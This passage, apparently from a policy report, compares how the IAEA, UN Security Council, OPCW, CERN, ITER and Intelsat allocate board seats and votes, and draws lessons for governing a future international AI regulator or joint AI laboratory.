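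Countries with designated seats have accepted the amendment at a much higher rate than the rest of the membership. Eight of the thirteen designated members on the 2025–26 board have accepted it; the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia have not. Only ten African countries have accepted it. Of the five countries that began the campaign in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. China supported the claims of Africa and of the Middle East and South Asia in 1987, according to an IAEA board record, but has not accepted the amendment that would enlarge the board.

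Some governments may object to the list or think that 43 seats are now too few. Others have probably never got round to accepting the amendment. On the same day in 1999, the assembly approved a second amendment, which would let the agency budget for two years at a time. That isn't in force either. Many governments accepted both on the same date. Overheid.nl's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* shows that Australia accepted the budget change in 2014, but it hasn't accepted the larger board. Parliaments have little reason to hurry over an amendment whose benefits depend on dozens of other countries and on a list that nobody has agreed.

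### What a founding text should leave adjustable

The IAEA has found it much easier to let states attend meetings than to give them a vote on the board. In 1962 the board could invite Ghana and Tunisia as observers without amending the statute. In 1988 it opened its committees on technical assistance and the budget to states without a board seat. It can also let other states speak at its meetings. An AI treaty should allow all of this from the start, but countries without board seats would still want them.

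The number of seats could follow a formula. In 1982 Spain proposed dividing the agency's membership by a figure the board would set, so that the board would grow as states joined. Argentina later suggested limiting the board to a third of the membership. For an agency with 180 members, that would allow up to 60 seats, probably too many for a body that makes decisions about inspections. A treaty could instead set a minimum and maximum board size and let the assembly choose a number between them by a two-thirds vote.

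The test for a designated seat should be even easier to change. "Most advanced in atomic energy" has lasted since 1956 partly because nobody defined it, which left the choice to the board. An AI treaty that named a specific measure, such as the number of advanced chips in a country, could become outdated within a few years. The measures and their weights would be better in an annex that the assembly could revise without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

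A country that benefits from the old weights would still have a reason to block new ones. One remedy would be for the annex to expire about every five years. If the members had not agreed on a replacement by then, the assembly would fill the designated seats by election until they did. The countries most likely to be designated would then have the strongest reason to reach a deal.

Setting the required number of acceptances when an amendment is approved would also help, but it would not have been enough at the IAEA. The 1999 amendment still hasn't received even the number of acceptances it needed in 2007. Separating the number of seats from the dispute over which area each country belonged to would have helped more.

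This flexibility may deter leading AI countries from joining, because other members could vote them off the board. Belgium warned in 1985 that no reform of the IAEA board would succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of votes that can defeat a decision requiring two-thirds. An AI treaty could offer a similar assurance by fixing a minimum share of designated seats in its main text, where only a full amendment could change it. The annex would determine which countries filled those seats.

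## Permanent seats: the UN Security Council has them, the chemical weapons body does not

The firmest assurance that founders can give a powerful country is a permanent seat on the board, written into the treaty. The founders of the United Nations gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945, each with a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, negotiated nearly half a century later, member countries elect the whole of the OPCW's board, although the treaty favours countries with large chemical industries for some seats. Russia, which belongs to both organisations, has kept its Security Council seat throughout the war in Ukraine but has had no seat on the OPCW's board since May 2024.

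### Five permanent members and ten elected ones

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Article 23 of the UN Charter sets its size at 15. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. Under the Charter, the Assembly should consider first a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also fair geographical distribution. A member whose term is ending cannot stand again immediately.

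Five of the UN's 193 members hold permanent seats, so the other 188 share the ten elected seats. If they took equal turns, each would serve two years out of about 38, compared with two out of fourteen at the IAEA. In practice, Japan has served twelve terms, while more than 50 states have never served.

Each Council member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes. Any nine are enough on procedural matters. On all other matters, the nine must include the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, although in practice a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining.

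A single permanent member can block any substantive decision, but even all five together need votes from at least four of the ten elected members to pass one. Elected members have much less power than the permanent five, but seven of them can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

### The bargain of 1945

The case for permanent seats rested on the failure of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which the United States never joined and several other great powers left. The governments that planned the UN reasoned that only the strongest countries had the armies and money to enforce peace, so the organisation's decisions would have little effect without them. They expected these powers to stay out or leave if a majority of smaller states could commit the great powers' troops or turn the organisation against them. Some drafts for an AI body copy the Security Council's five permanent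 members for much the same reason.

Smaller states objected to the veto when the UN's founders met in San Francisco. Australia proposed removing it from decisions on settling disputes peacefully, but the proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter. The US Senate then approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

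The threat to stay out was probably real, at least for the United States, whose Senate had kept it out of the League. But the argument is also that permanent seats keep powerful states from leaving, and the League's own history counts against that. Japan, Germany and Italy all had permanent seats on the League's council, where most decisions needed unanimity, yet all three left in the 1930s, when the League stood in the way of what they wanted to do. Brazil's case supports the argument better, because it gave notice that it would leave in 1926 after failing to get a permanent seat.

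No permanent member has left the UN. The closest any came to leaving was in 1950, when the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for about seven months over who should represent China. Because it was absent, it could not veto the council's recommendation of military help for South Korea, and its delegate returned that August. But almost no state without a permanent seat has left either. Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and returned the next year.

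The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of the claim about joining. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the OPCW, although it offered them neither a permanent seat nor a veto. They could expect to sit on its board almost continuously because of their chemical industries, but this was not guaranteed. So powerful states will sometimes join a body that gives them less than the Security Council gave them in 1945.

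How much protection powerful states want before they join an organisation probably depends on what it can do to them. The OPCW, which has no permanent seats, can inspect a chemical plant, but it can't send troops or order economic sanctions. An AI body that only checked safety reports might attract the United States and China on similar terms. If it could order them to shut down a data centre, they would probably ask for much stronger protection.

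### A list fixed in 1945

The five permanent members were the main victors of the Second World War, or countries that the victors wanted to treat as such. The Charter text published by the United Nations still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". The Republic of China lost its seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The members changed who occupied these two seats, but they have never added a country to the list or removed one.

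Changing the list requires an amendment. Two-thirds of all UN members must approve it, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members, must ratify it, so each of the five can protect its own position indefinitely. The five don't always block reform. UN members have enlarged the council once, from 11 seats to 15, by adding elected seats. When the General Assembly approved the change in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against it and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified it by 1965. The amendment also raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, according to a note to the United Nations Charter, but did not change the veto.

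Since then the UN has grown much faster than the council. In 1945 the council had 11 seats for 51 UN members, or 22%. It now has 15 for 193, or 8%, which is less than half the share of IAEA members that sit on the IAEA's board.

Governments have held formal negotiations on another enlargement since 2009. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves. African governments want two for their continent, with the same veto as the five existing permanent members. A group that includes Italy, Pakistan, South Korea, Mexico and Argentina opposes any new permanent seats and would add only elected ones. Several of its members have a neighbour among the candidates, so new permanent seats could mean that India permanently outranks Pakistan and Brazil permanently outranks Argentina.

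In September 2024 the UN's members promised in their Pact for the Future to enlarge the council and to give priority to Africa's claim. Earlier that month the United States had said it would support two permanent African seats, but without a veto. By 2026 the talks had not produced an amendment, and governments still disagreed about whether to create new permanent seats.

An AI body with a fixed list of permanent members would probably have this problem sooner. Britain and France were among the most powerful countries in the world in 1945 and lost that standing over decades. A country could lose a lead in AI in a few years, and would then have a strong reason to refuse to ratify its own removal.

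### Voting on their own cases

To keep members from judging their own disputes, the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover sanctions or military force, and members have rarely insisted on it even where it applies.

Permanent members have used their vetoes to protect themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. In February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored the attack and had the support of 11 of the Council's 15 members. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, which embarrasses the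 country that cast it, but the Assembly can't override the veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stricter rule for its most intrusive inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and the suspect may not refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the board has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

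The inspection therefore goes ahead unless nearly everyone else thinks it's an abuse. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a real confrontation. The rule would still suit an AI regulator, because the countries with the most influence on the regulator's board would also be the ones it most needed to inspect.

### The price of an elected member's vote

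Even when the permanent members agree, they need four elected members' votes, which gives them a reason to court those members. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker looked for signs of this in aid budgets. They compared the aid each country received while on the council with what it received in other years, adjusting for changes in aid that affected all countries at once.

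A country's aid from the United States rose by 59% when it joined the council, and its aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, the increase was about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years with major diplomatic events, which the two economists identified from newspaper coverage of the council, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. The increase began around the time a country was elected and disappeared after it left the council. Most of the UN money came through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

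The timing makes other explanations harder to believe, because a country's poverty doesn't suddenly worsen when it wins a seat and improve when its term ends.

Loans from the IMF, where the United States has the largest vote, show a similar pattern. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Raymond Vreeland examined 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that elected council members were more likely than other countries to be in an IMF programme, even after accounting for economic and political conditions. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), they studied up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries and found that council members' loans had about 30% fewer conditions.

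These studies measure what elected members received. They can't show that the money changed any votes, since a donor might have been rewarding a friend that would have supported it anyway. In at least one well-known case, a member was punished for its vote. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's delegate that this was the most expensive vote he had ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid.

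A seat on the Security Council does not necessarily benefit a country's citizens. In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2010) found that elected members grew more slowly than comparable countries and became less democratic, especially if they were not democracies to begin with. They suggest that the extra aid members receive lets leaders buy support instead of governing well.

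On an AI board, the obvious bribe would be cheap computing power or early access to a powerful model. Either could be worth far more to a small country than $16 million. A larger board would make each vote less likely to decide the result, and so less valuable to a buyer. Secret ballots would also help, because a buyer couldn't check how a member had voted. But they would also keep citizens from knowing how their own government had voted on a dangerous model, which seems a serious drawback for decisions of that kind.

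### Forty-one elected seats

The OPCW gives its leading countries an advantage without naming them. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each region a fixed number of seats and reserves some of them for the states with the most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
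| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America, alternating | 1 | – |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Seats reserved for industrial powers make up 39% of the OPCW's board, close to the 37% that the IAEA reserves for its designated members. The OPCW's arrangement is looser. It applies only "as a rule", and although each region should rely on published data about its members' industries, it must also consider "other regional factors". The region then nominates candidates, and the assembly elects them. An industrial power therefore depends on its neighbours' goodwill and, if they disagree, on the votes of the whole membership.

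The treaty also does not ban immediate re-election. Pakistan, for instance, won another term in November 2025, according to the Pakistani Foreign Ministry's *Pakistan re-elected to the Executive Council* (2025). A large industrial country can therefore stay on the board for decades, as Russia did from the organisation's founding in 1997 until 2024.

Members of the chemical weapons body can reopen this formula more easily than UN members can reopen theirs. Once states have destroyed their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, a majority of the board can ask the assembly to review the board's composition. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023) records that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. But the treaty article doesn't specify whether a review could change the regional shares without an amendment, and any region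 set to lose seats would surely argue that it couldn't.

Wasil and colleagues group the OPCW with the IAEA as bodies that give technologically advanced countries additional or permanent powers. They suggest that an AI agreement might do the same through permanent seats or extra decision-making power. That description only partly fits the OPCW, because an industrial country holds its seat on the board by a custom that the other members can suspend.

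### How Russia lost its seat

In November 2023, Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania stood for Eastern Europe's three open seats on the chemical weapons body's board. The region couldn't agree on which three to choose, so the assembly voted by secret ballot. Russia came last and lost its place for the first time in the organisation's history, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023) reported. It has stood every year since and has lost each time.

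| Election | Seats | Elected, with votes where known | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 65 |
| November 2024 | 2 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| November 2025 | 3 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine | 51 |
| November 2026 | 2 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

The 2023 figures come from *for the first time, Russia did not get into the Executive Board*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The 2024 and 2025 vote counts come from two reports by the Russian state agency TASS, *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* and *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. The second omits Ukraine's election win, which the Slovenian government's *Slovenia elected to the Executive Council* (2025) includes. The latest totals come from Ukraine's foreign ministry, as quoted in UNN's *Россия в четвёртый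 раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

In 2023, Russia finished one vote short of the required 66 and 11 votes behind Lithuania, which took the last seat. TASS has repeatedly described the result as one vote short, which is misleading because it omits the gap with Lithuania.

The vote totals in that election add up to 390, exactly three for each of 130 states. It looks as if every state had to vote for three of the four candidates, one for each seat. If so, 65 states left out Russia, 54 left out Lithuania, seven left out Poland and four left out Ukraine.

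Lithuania then beat Russia by 11 votes because 65 states left out Russia and only 54 left out Lithuania. The other 11 states voted for both. If those 11 had been free to support Russia without also supporting Lithuania, the two might have tied at 65. The *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation* (2024) complained about an "invented formula" for the elections that contradicted "freedom of choice". It didn't describe the formula, but a rule requiring full ballots would fit the complaint.

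The rule can't explain the later defeats. The totals for 2024 and 2026 are also consistent with every voting state casting a full ballot, 135 states in 2024 and 137 in 2026. In that case, the share of voters that left Russia off their ballots would have risen as the war went on, from half in 2023 to 59% in 2024 and 66% in 2026.

A working group open to all members reported in 2025 that it could not reach consensus on how to run these elections because of a "strong divergence of views", according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The assembly extended the group's mandate for another year.

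### Russia's case for a seat

Russia has a good argument under the treaty's criterion. Article VIII reserves one of Eastern Europe's five seats for the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, and Lysogorsky said that Russia was that country. In TASS's *Russia meets all criteria for joining OPCW Executive Council*, Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, added that Russia had 37% of the region's chemical facilities open to OPCW inspection. Russia has the most to inspect in Eastern Europe, but since losing its seat it has had no vote on the council that oversees the inspectors.

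The other side relied on Russia's conduct. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the result to Russia's attack on another treaty member and its violations of the treaty. The United States has accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies such accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine. Voters have some room to consider all this under Article VIII, which also requires them to pay regard to "political and security interests" when they choose the board.

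Russia blames its neighbours' alliances. Tarabrin told the assembly in 2024 that 18 of the group's 23 members belonged to the European Union and NATO or aligned themselves with them, according to TASS. That may well explain why the group never agreed to put Russia forward, but it doesn't explain the vote of the full assembly, because at least 99 of Poland's 117 votes in 2026 came from countries other than those 18.

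The Russian foreign ministry instead blamed those votes on threats and "financial and economic blackmail" by Western governments, China Daily reported. The studies of Security Council members make it reasonable to suspect that money sometimes influences votes at international organisations. But a secret ballot makes this accusation very hard to test, and Western governments would also have found it hard to check whether any pressure had worked.

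After the November 2026 vote Tarabrin complained that countries with shared military and political interests would hold more than a third of the board, as the Russian agency Sputnik reported in *俄常驻代表* (2026). His arithmetic is plausible, because from May 2027 Eastern Europe's five seats will belong to Estonia, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine. With the Western group's ten seats, that makes 15, and 14 are enough to block a decision of substance. Not every Western member belongs to NATO, but most of them usually vote together on Russia. To pass a decision of substance, they would still need another 13 votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

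### What a guaranteed seat would have changed

A permanent seat would have spared Russia all four defeats, but it would also have removed one reason for Russia to cooperate. In March 2023 Russia reportedly offered to support Romania as chair of the board if other members let Russia keep its own seat. They refused. Russia usually tried to block the annual report, but it did not try to at the board's July meeting. *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) suggests that Russia was being more cooperative to protect its seat. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The account of the offer comes from one unnamed official, and the paper's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is an American think tank that wants the OPCW to suspend Russia.

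A guaranteed seat without a veto would have changed few of the board's decisions. In October 2023, while it was still on the board, Russia forced a vote on the budget and lost by 34 to four, with three abstentions. The other side needed only 28 votes. Russia and its allies have delayed decisions at the OPCW but have not had the 14 seats needed to block them. However, at a conference to review the treaty in May 2023, where the rules required consensus, they prevented the other members from adopting a final document.

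When Russia lost its seat, it mainly lost a place in the negotiations before each vote and a chance to make its case to the board. Lithuania gained both. In *Outcome of Lithuania's OPCW Executive Council membership*, its foreign ministry described using the seat to press for action against Russia over chemical weapons in Ukraine.

A veto would have mattered far more, as the investigations of chemical attacks in Syria show. A joint UN-OPCW team investigating who was responsible had blamed Syria's government, a Russian ally, for several attacks. In late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify attackers in Syria. Russia opposed this too, but it had only one vote at the OPCW. In 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

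The OPCW cannot impose binding sanctions, and when it refers a grave case to the Security Council, Russia can again use its veto. An AI regulator that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would have the same weakness, even if no country had a veto on its own board.

Russia has remained a member of the OPCW. After the first defeat, its foreign ministry promised to keep playing an active role, according to China Daily. Its delegates attended the November 2025 assembly, and the OPCW's report lists Russia as one of the ten members of the committee that checks delegates' credentials. This counts against the prediction that a great power will leave if it loses its seat. But leaving a treaty that bans chemical weapons would look like an admission of wanting them, and Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. Leaving an AI treaty might bring less shame and a larger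 reward, especially for a country that expected to pull ahead of its rivals.

The IAEA offers a middle course. Its board designated Russia again in 2026, and the other members would find it hard to exclude Russia while technology remains the only test for designation. Russia has a vote there but no veto. A similar arrangement for an AI body would keep the United States and China on the board without letting either block a finding against its own companies. They might not join on those terms, but a reliable seat would be a much smaller concession for the founders to make than a veto.

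## Boards of shared laboratories and systems: CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN, ITER and Intelsat used their members' money to build particle accelerators, an experimental fusion reactor and the first global network of communications satellites. They are a better guide to how states might run a joint AI laboratory than the IAEA, the OPCW and the Security Council, which spend much of their time judging what states do. CERN, ITER and Intelsat did not reserve board seats for the most advanced countries. Their members argued more about whether a state that pays more should have more votes, and each organisation settled that differently.

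### CERN: a seat for every member

All 25 member states of CERN sit on its board, the Council. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state sends one or two delegates and has one vote. The Council is both assembly and board, so states do not need to rotate seats. Most decisions require a simple majority of the states voting. Starting a new research programme requires two-thirds of all members, or 17 of 25, and admitting a new member requires the approval of all 25.

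CERN began with 12 members and has grown slowly, partly because any member can reject an applicant. This helps explain why its Council still has room for every member. An AI laboratory open to every country could end up with a council of more than 190 members, which would probably have to delegate most of its work to a smaller board.

Each CERN member pays according to its average national income over the latest three years with available figures. For 2026, CERN set Germany's contribution at 252 million Swiss francs, a fifth of the members' total, and Estonia's at 2 million. The shares change as economies grow or shrink. Germany's has fallen from 21.1% on the 2024 scale to 20.4% now, while Poland's has risen from 3.1% to 3.3%.

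A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years, unless the Council accepts that the non-payment was beyond the member's control. Members can also stay out of some programmes, in which case they pay nothing towards them but usually can't vote on them.

Countries that help fund a shared laboratory do not always get a vote. CERN's associate members, such as India, can attend many meetings but cannot vote. India contributes 18.9 million Swiss francs in 2026, more than 11 of the 25 full members each contribute.

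### A budget vote at CERN

CERN's convention requires its Council to have a Scientific Policy Committee and a Finance Committee. The Scientific Policy Committee is made up of scientists chosen for their standing in the field and advises on which research is worth doing. The Finance Committee has representatives from every member state and reviews costs. Important papers can pass through both committees within a few days. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) was due to go to the Scientific Policy Committee on 22 and 23 June, the Finance Committee on 24 June and the Council on 25 June, according to the timetable on its cover.

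An AI laboratory could copy this separation so that scientists can advise on whether a training run is safe and worth doing without having to defend their governments' budgets.

CERN's Finance Committee gives large contributors some protection. Its terms of reference (CERN, 2022) require a double majority, of states and of contributions, for the most important recommendations. A budget recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. The states in favour must also provide at least 70% of the contributions of all states present, with abstentions counting as votes against, and at least 51% of the contributions of all members. CERN explained in an earlier draft resolution that financial decisions should be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

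If all 25 members attended and voted, the 2026 contributions would produce these results:

| States voting against | States in favour | Share of contributions in favour | Does the committee recommend the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Italy | 23 | 69.9% | No, too little money |
| United Kingdom and France | 23 | 72.0% | Yes |
| The eight largest contributors | 17 | 22.7% | No, too little money |
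| The nine smallest contributors | 16 | 94.2% | No, too few states |

Germany can therefore stop a recommendation with the help of the United Kingdom, France or Italy. The nine smallest contributors can also stop one, although they provide less than 6% of the money.

The large contributors have limited power to block a budget, because the committee only makes recommendations on it. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), a proposal that the committee does not support goes back for changes or further study. If the committee withholds support again, the Council may vote anyway. Each state has one vote, and the majority need not represent any minimum share of contributions. Seventeen states that provide 23% of the money could then adopt a budget opposed by the eight that provide the rest, while the nine smallest contributors could still block one.

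The smaller states would be reckless to use that power, because the eight could leave at the end of the following financial year and take more than three-quarters of the members' contributions with them. Both the Council's rules and the committee's encourage consensus, and small states have good reason to seek it because they rely on larger contributors.

CERN's next accelerator will put more strain on this arrangement. The Council aims to be ready to decide on it by 2028, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. All 25 states will have a vote, but Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy currently provide 58% of the members' contributions.

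### ITER: weighted votes that rarely settled anything

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through its nuclear energy community, Euratom. All seven sit on the ITER Council. Europe bears about 45% of the construction cost, and each of the other members about 9%.

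ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires unanimity for the biggest decisions. These include appointing the director, setting the total budget, changing how members share the cost and admitting a new member. On most other matters, including the annual budget, members must try to reach consensus. If they can't, the Council votes, and each member's votes reflect its contribution.

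The ITER treaty leaves the voting weights and the required majority to the Council's rules of procedure. If votes were proportional to each member's share of construction costs and a simple majority were enough, Europe and any one partner could outvote the other five. The six partners could outvote Europe only if they all voted together.

In practice, a single member could often hold up a routine decision, even though the rules give no member that power. In a 2014 statement to the US Congress, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the ITER Council, wrote that any one member could block a decision about cost or schedule just by withholding its agreement.

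ITER's members had little reason to force a vote because of how they pay. Most contributions are finished components, which each member orders through its own national or European agency, so a design change can leave one member with a large bill while the others pay nothing.

Europe, for example, was to make seven of the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea the other two, and their manufacturers used different techniques. Any change to one part could affect others. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, an article by ITER's then director Bernard Bigot, put the cost of the resulting exchanges between ITER, its members and their suppliers at tens of millions of euros. If the Council had outvoted a member, it would still have needed that member's agency to order the new part.

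Bigot told Nuclear Engineering International that one discussion had lasted six years without a definite answer. He thought the members had mixed up the questions of which design was best and who should pay for it.

There were early warnings about ITER's management. In *Fusion Energy* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed the need for consensus on critical management decisions among ITER's challenges. The ITER treaty requires an independent review of management every two years. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), an Indian team's review in 2011 raised many of the problems that a second team found in 2013.

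The second team was much blunter, warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control" and telling the Council to start acting like a board of directors. ITER (2014) announced that in February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, including changes to how the Council itself worked. Iotti said that the Council's attitude had changed since 2011. Pressure from Congress probably helped too, since the chair of the Senate subcommittee that funded ITER was threatening to eliminate the American contribution.

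The reforms changed who made decisions and who paid, but not the treaty's voting rules. The Council gave Bigot, who took over in 2015, authority over technical and financial matters for the whole project, he said in an interview with ITER. A new executive board brought him together with the members' agencies. If an agency head disagreed with him about a design change, the Council would settle the dispute within a short, fixed time, according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*. The Council also created a reserve fund so all members would share the cost of necessary changes.

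It's hard to tell how much the reforms helped. The schedule the Council endorsed in 2016 set the reactor's start-up for 2025, but in 2024 ITER proposed to begin research operations in 2034. Faulty components and the pandemic caused some of that delay, and such a novel machine might have been late under any board. The earlier record was no better, since between 2005 and 2014 the estimated cost of the American contribution rose from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion and its completion date slipped from 2013 to 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*.

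ITER has been much better at keeping its members. None could give notice during the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Russia has kept its seat on the Council since it invaded Ukraine, because members are not elected to the Council. ITER is a rare example of the United States, China and Russia managing a large technical project together. Its members also argued for six years about a component. ITER could tolerate that delay, but a joint AI laboratory that took so long over a design would be building an obsolete system.

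### Intelsat: votes that followed use

When states founded Intelsat in 1964, the United States was far enough ahead in satellite technology to build a system alone. It gave up some control in return for partners and the political benefits of an international organisation. Each government could appoint a telecommunications operator to invest and vote on its behalf. The United States was represented by Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, so companies have sat on the board of an international organisation before.

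Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 based each member's investment and votes on forecasts of its international telephone traffic. The United States received 61% of the votes, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%.

Those figures would have let the United States win every vote by simple majority, so on important questions the agreement required the members in favour to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it also needed some support from Europe.

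On some matters, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the board had not reached a decision within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so European members acting together could delay the United States on these matters but not stop it. The match is so exact that the negotiators probably intended this. Nothing could pass without the United States, because all the other members combined had 39%.

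An Intelsat member needed a 1.5% investment share for a seat on the board, but smaller investors could pool their shares. Denmark and Norway had 0.4% each and Sweden had 0.7%, exactly enough for a joint seat. Spain and Portugal could also reach 1.5% together.

The agreement also set aside up to 17% for countries that joined later, and every existing share would shrink in proportion. Even if newcomers took all of it, the United States would still have 50.6%. Other members wanted to end this guaranteed majority, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 removed it.

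Under the new rules, each member's investment share followed its use of the satellites. As other countries used them more, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s. The United States lost its dominance without any country having to vote it off the board or amend the treaty. At the IAEA, by contrast, all the early leaders still held designated seats in 2025.

The permanent agreements also limited the power of any one large user. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other board members divided any excess equally. An important decision needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, however few votes they held.

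Suppose, for example, that the United States had 40% of the votes on a board of 27 and opposed a proposal. The other 26 members would have only 60%, short of two-thirds, but they could pass it by the second route, which would require 24 members in favour. The proposal would still pass if two of them sided with the United States, but not if three did. A large user therefore needed three allies to block a decision and at least three to pass one.

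Small users kept the right to pool their shares. The members reset the minimum share for a seat each year, aiming for about 20 seats on the board. Five or more small users from the same part of the world could also claim a joint seat whatever their combined share, but the board could have no more than five such seats. Every government also had one vote in Intelsat's assembly, which had much less control over the business than the board.

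The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, but it had little international telephone traffic, so the formula would have given it only a small share. It stayed out, and in 1971 it and its allies founded Intersputnik, a rival organisation that gave each state one vote. An AI body that based shares only on the use of its own services could likewise offer very little to a country with excellent models of its own.

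Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from undersea cables and private satellites had weakened the case for a system run by governments.

### Could an AI body use a formula?

Formula-based votes would have a great advantage for an AI body, because nobody would have to decide that a country had fallen behind. The new leader would pay more or use more, and its votes would rise automatically.

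This works only if the formula measures something hard to dispute. Intelsat could count the traffic on its satellites, and a member that overstated its use would have to invest more. A joint AI laboratory could do much the same with computing time on its own machines. A country's overall standing in AI would be much harder to measure, and any formula based on it would revive the IAEA's quarrel over weights.

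A formula that ties votes to use can also increase the leader's power. American influence in Intelsat shrank because other countries' use grew faster. If one country pulled far ahead in AI, its share of the votes would grow, so an AI laboratory would need something like Intelsat's 40% limit on a member's share. Intelsat's rule that all but three members could pass a decision may be even more useful, since it would stop two or three AI powers from blocking everyone else.

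For a regulator, basing votes on how much each member paid would be a mistake. It would naturally fund inspections by charging for each data centre inspected, so the countries with the most to inspect would have the most votes on the findings. One vote per state, with no vote on a member's own case, would work better.

Deciding how much say to give countries that pay nothing is harder for an AI laboratory than it was for Intelsat. A country that did not use Intelsat had little to lose if the Intelsat board chose a poor satellite, but an AI laboratory could release a system that helped criminals attack computers anywhere, including in countries that had no say in the decision. Intelsat's regional seats offer a partial solution, though their holders still had to be investors. An AI laboratory could leave spending decisions to its contributors and give the other countries a few board seats with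 a vote on safety and release.

The comparison with an AI body is weakest on secrecy. CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. ITER's members may use what the project produces only for peaceful purposes, and they license new inventions to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. Members give up little by making these promises, because a discovery about subatomic particles is unlikely to give any of them a military advantage soon.

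A frontier AI model could give its owner such an advantage immediately, and anyone who copied it could use it. Members of an AI laboratory would therefore care about who could see the model as well as how many votes they had. If all 25 members of a CERN-like body had full access, the model would be only as secure as the member with the weakest security. If only a few had access, the other members would be paying for a model they could not check.

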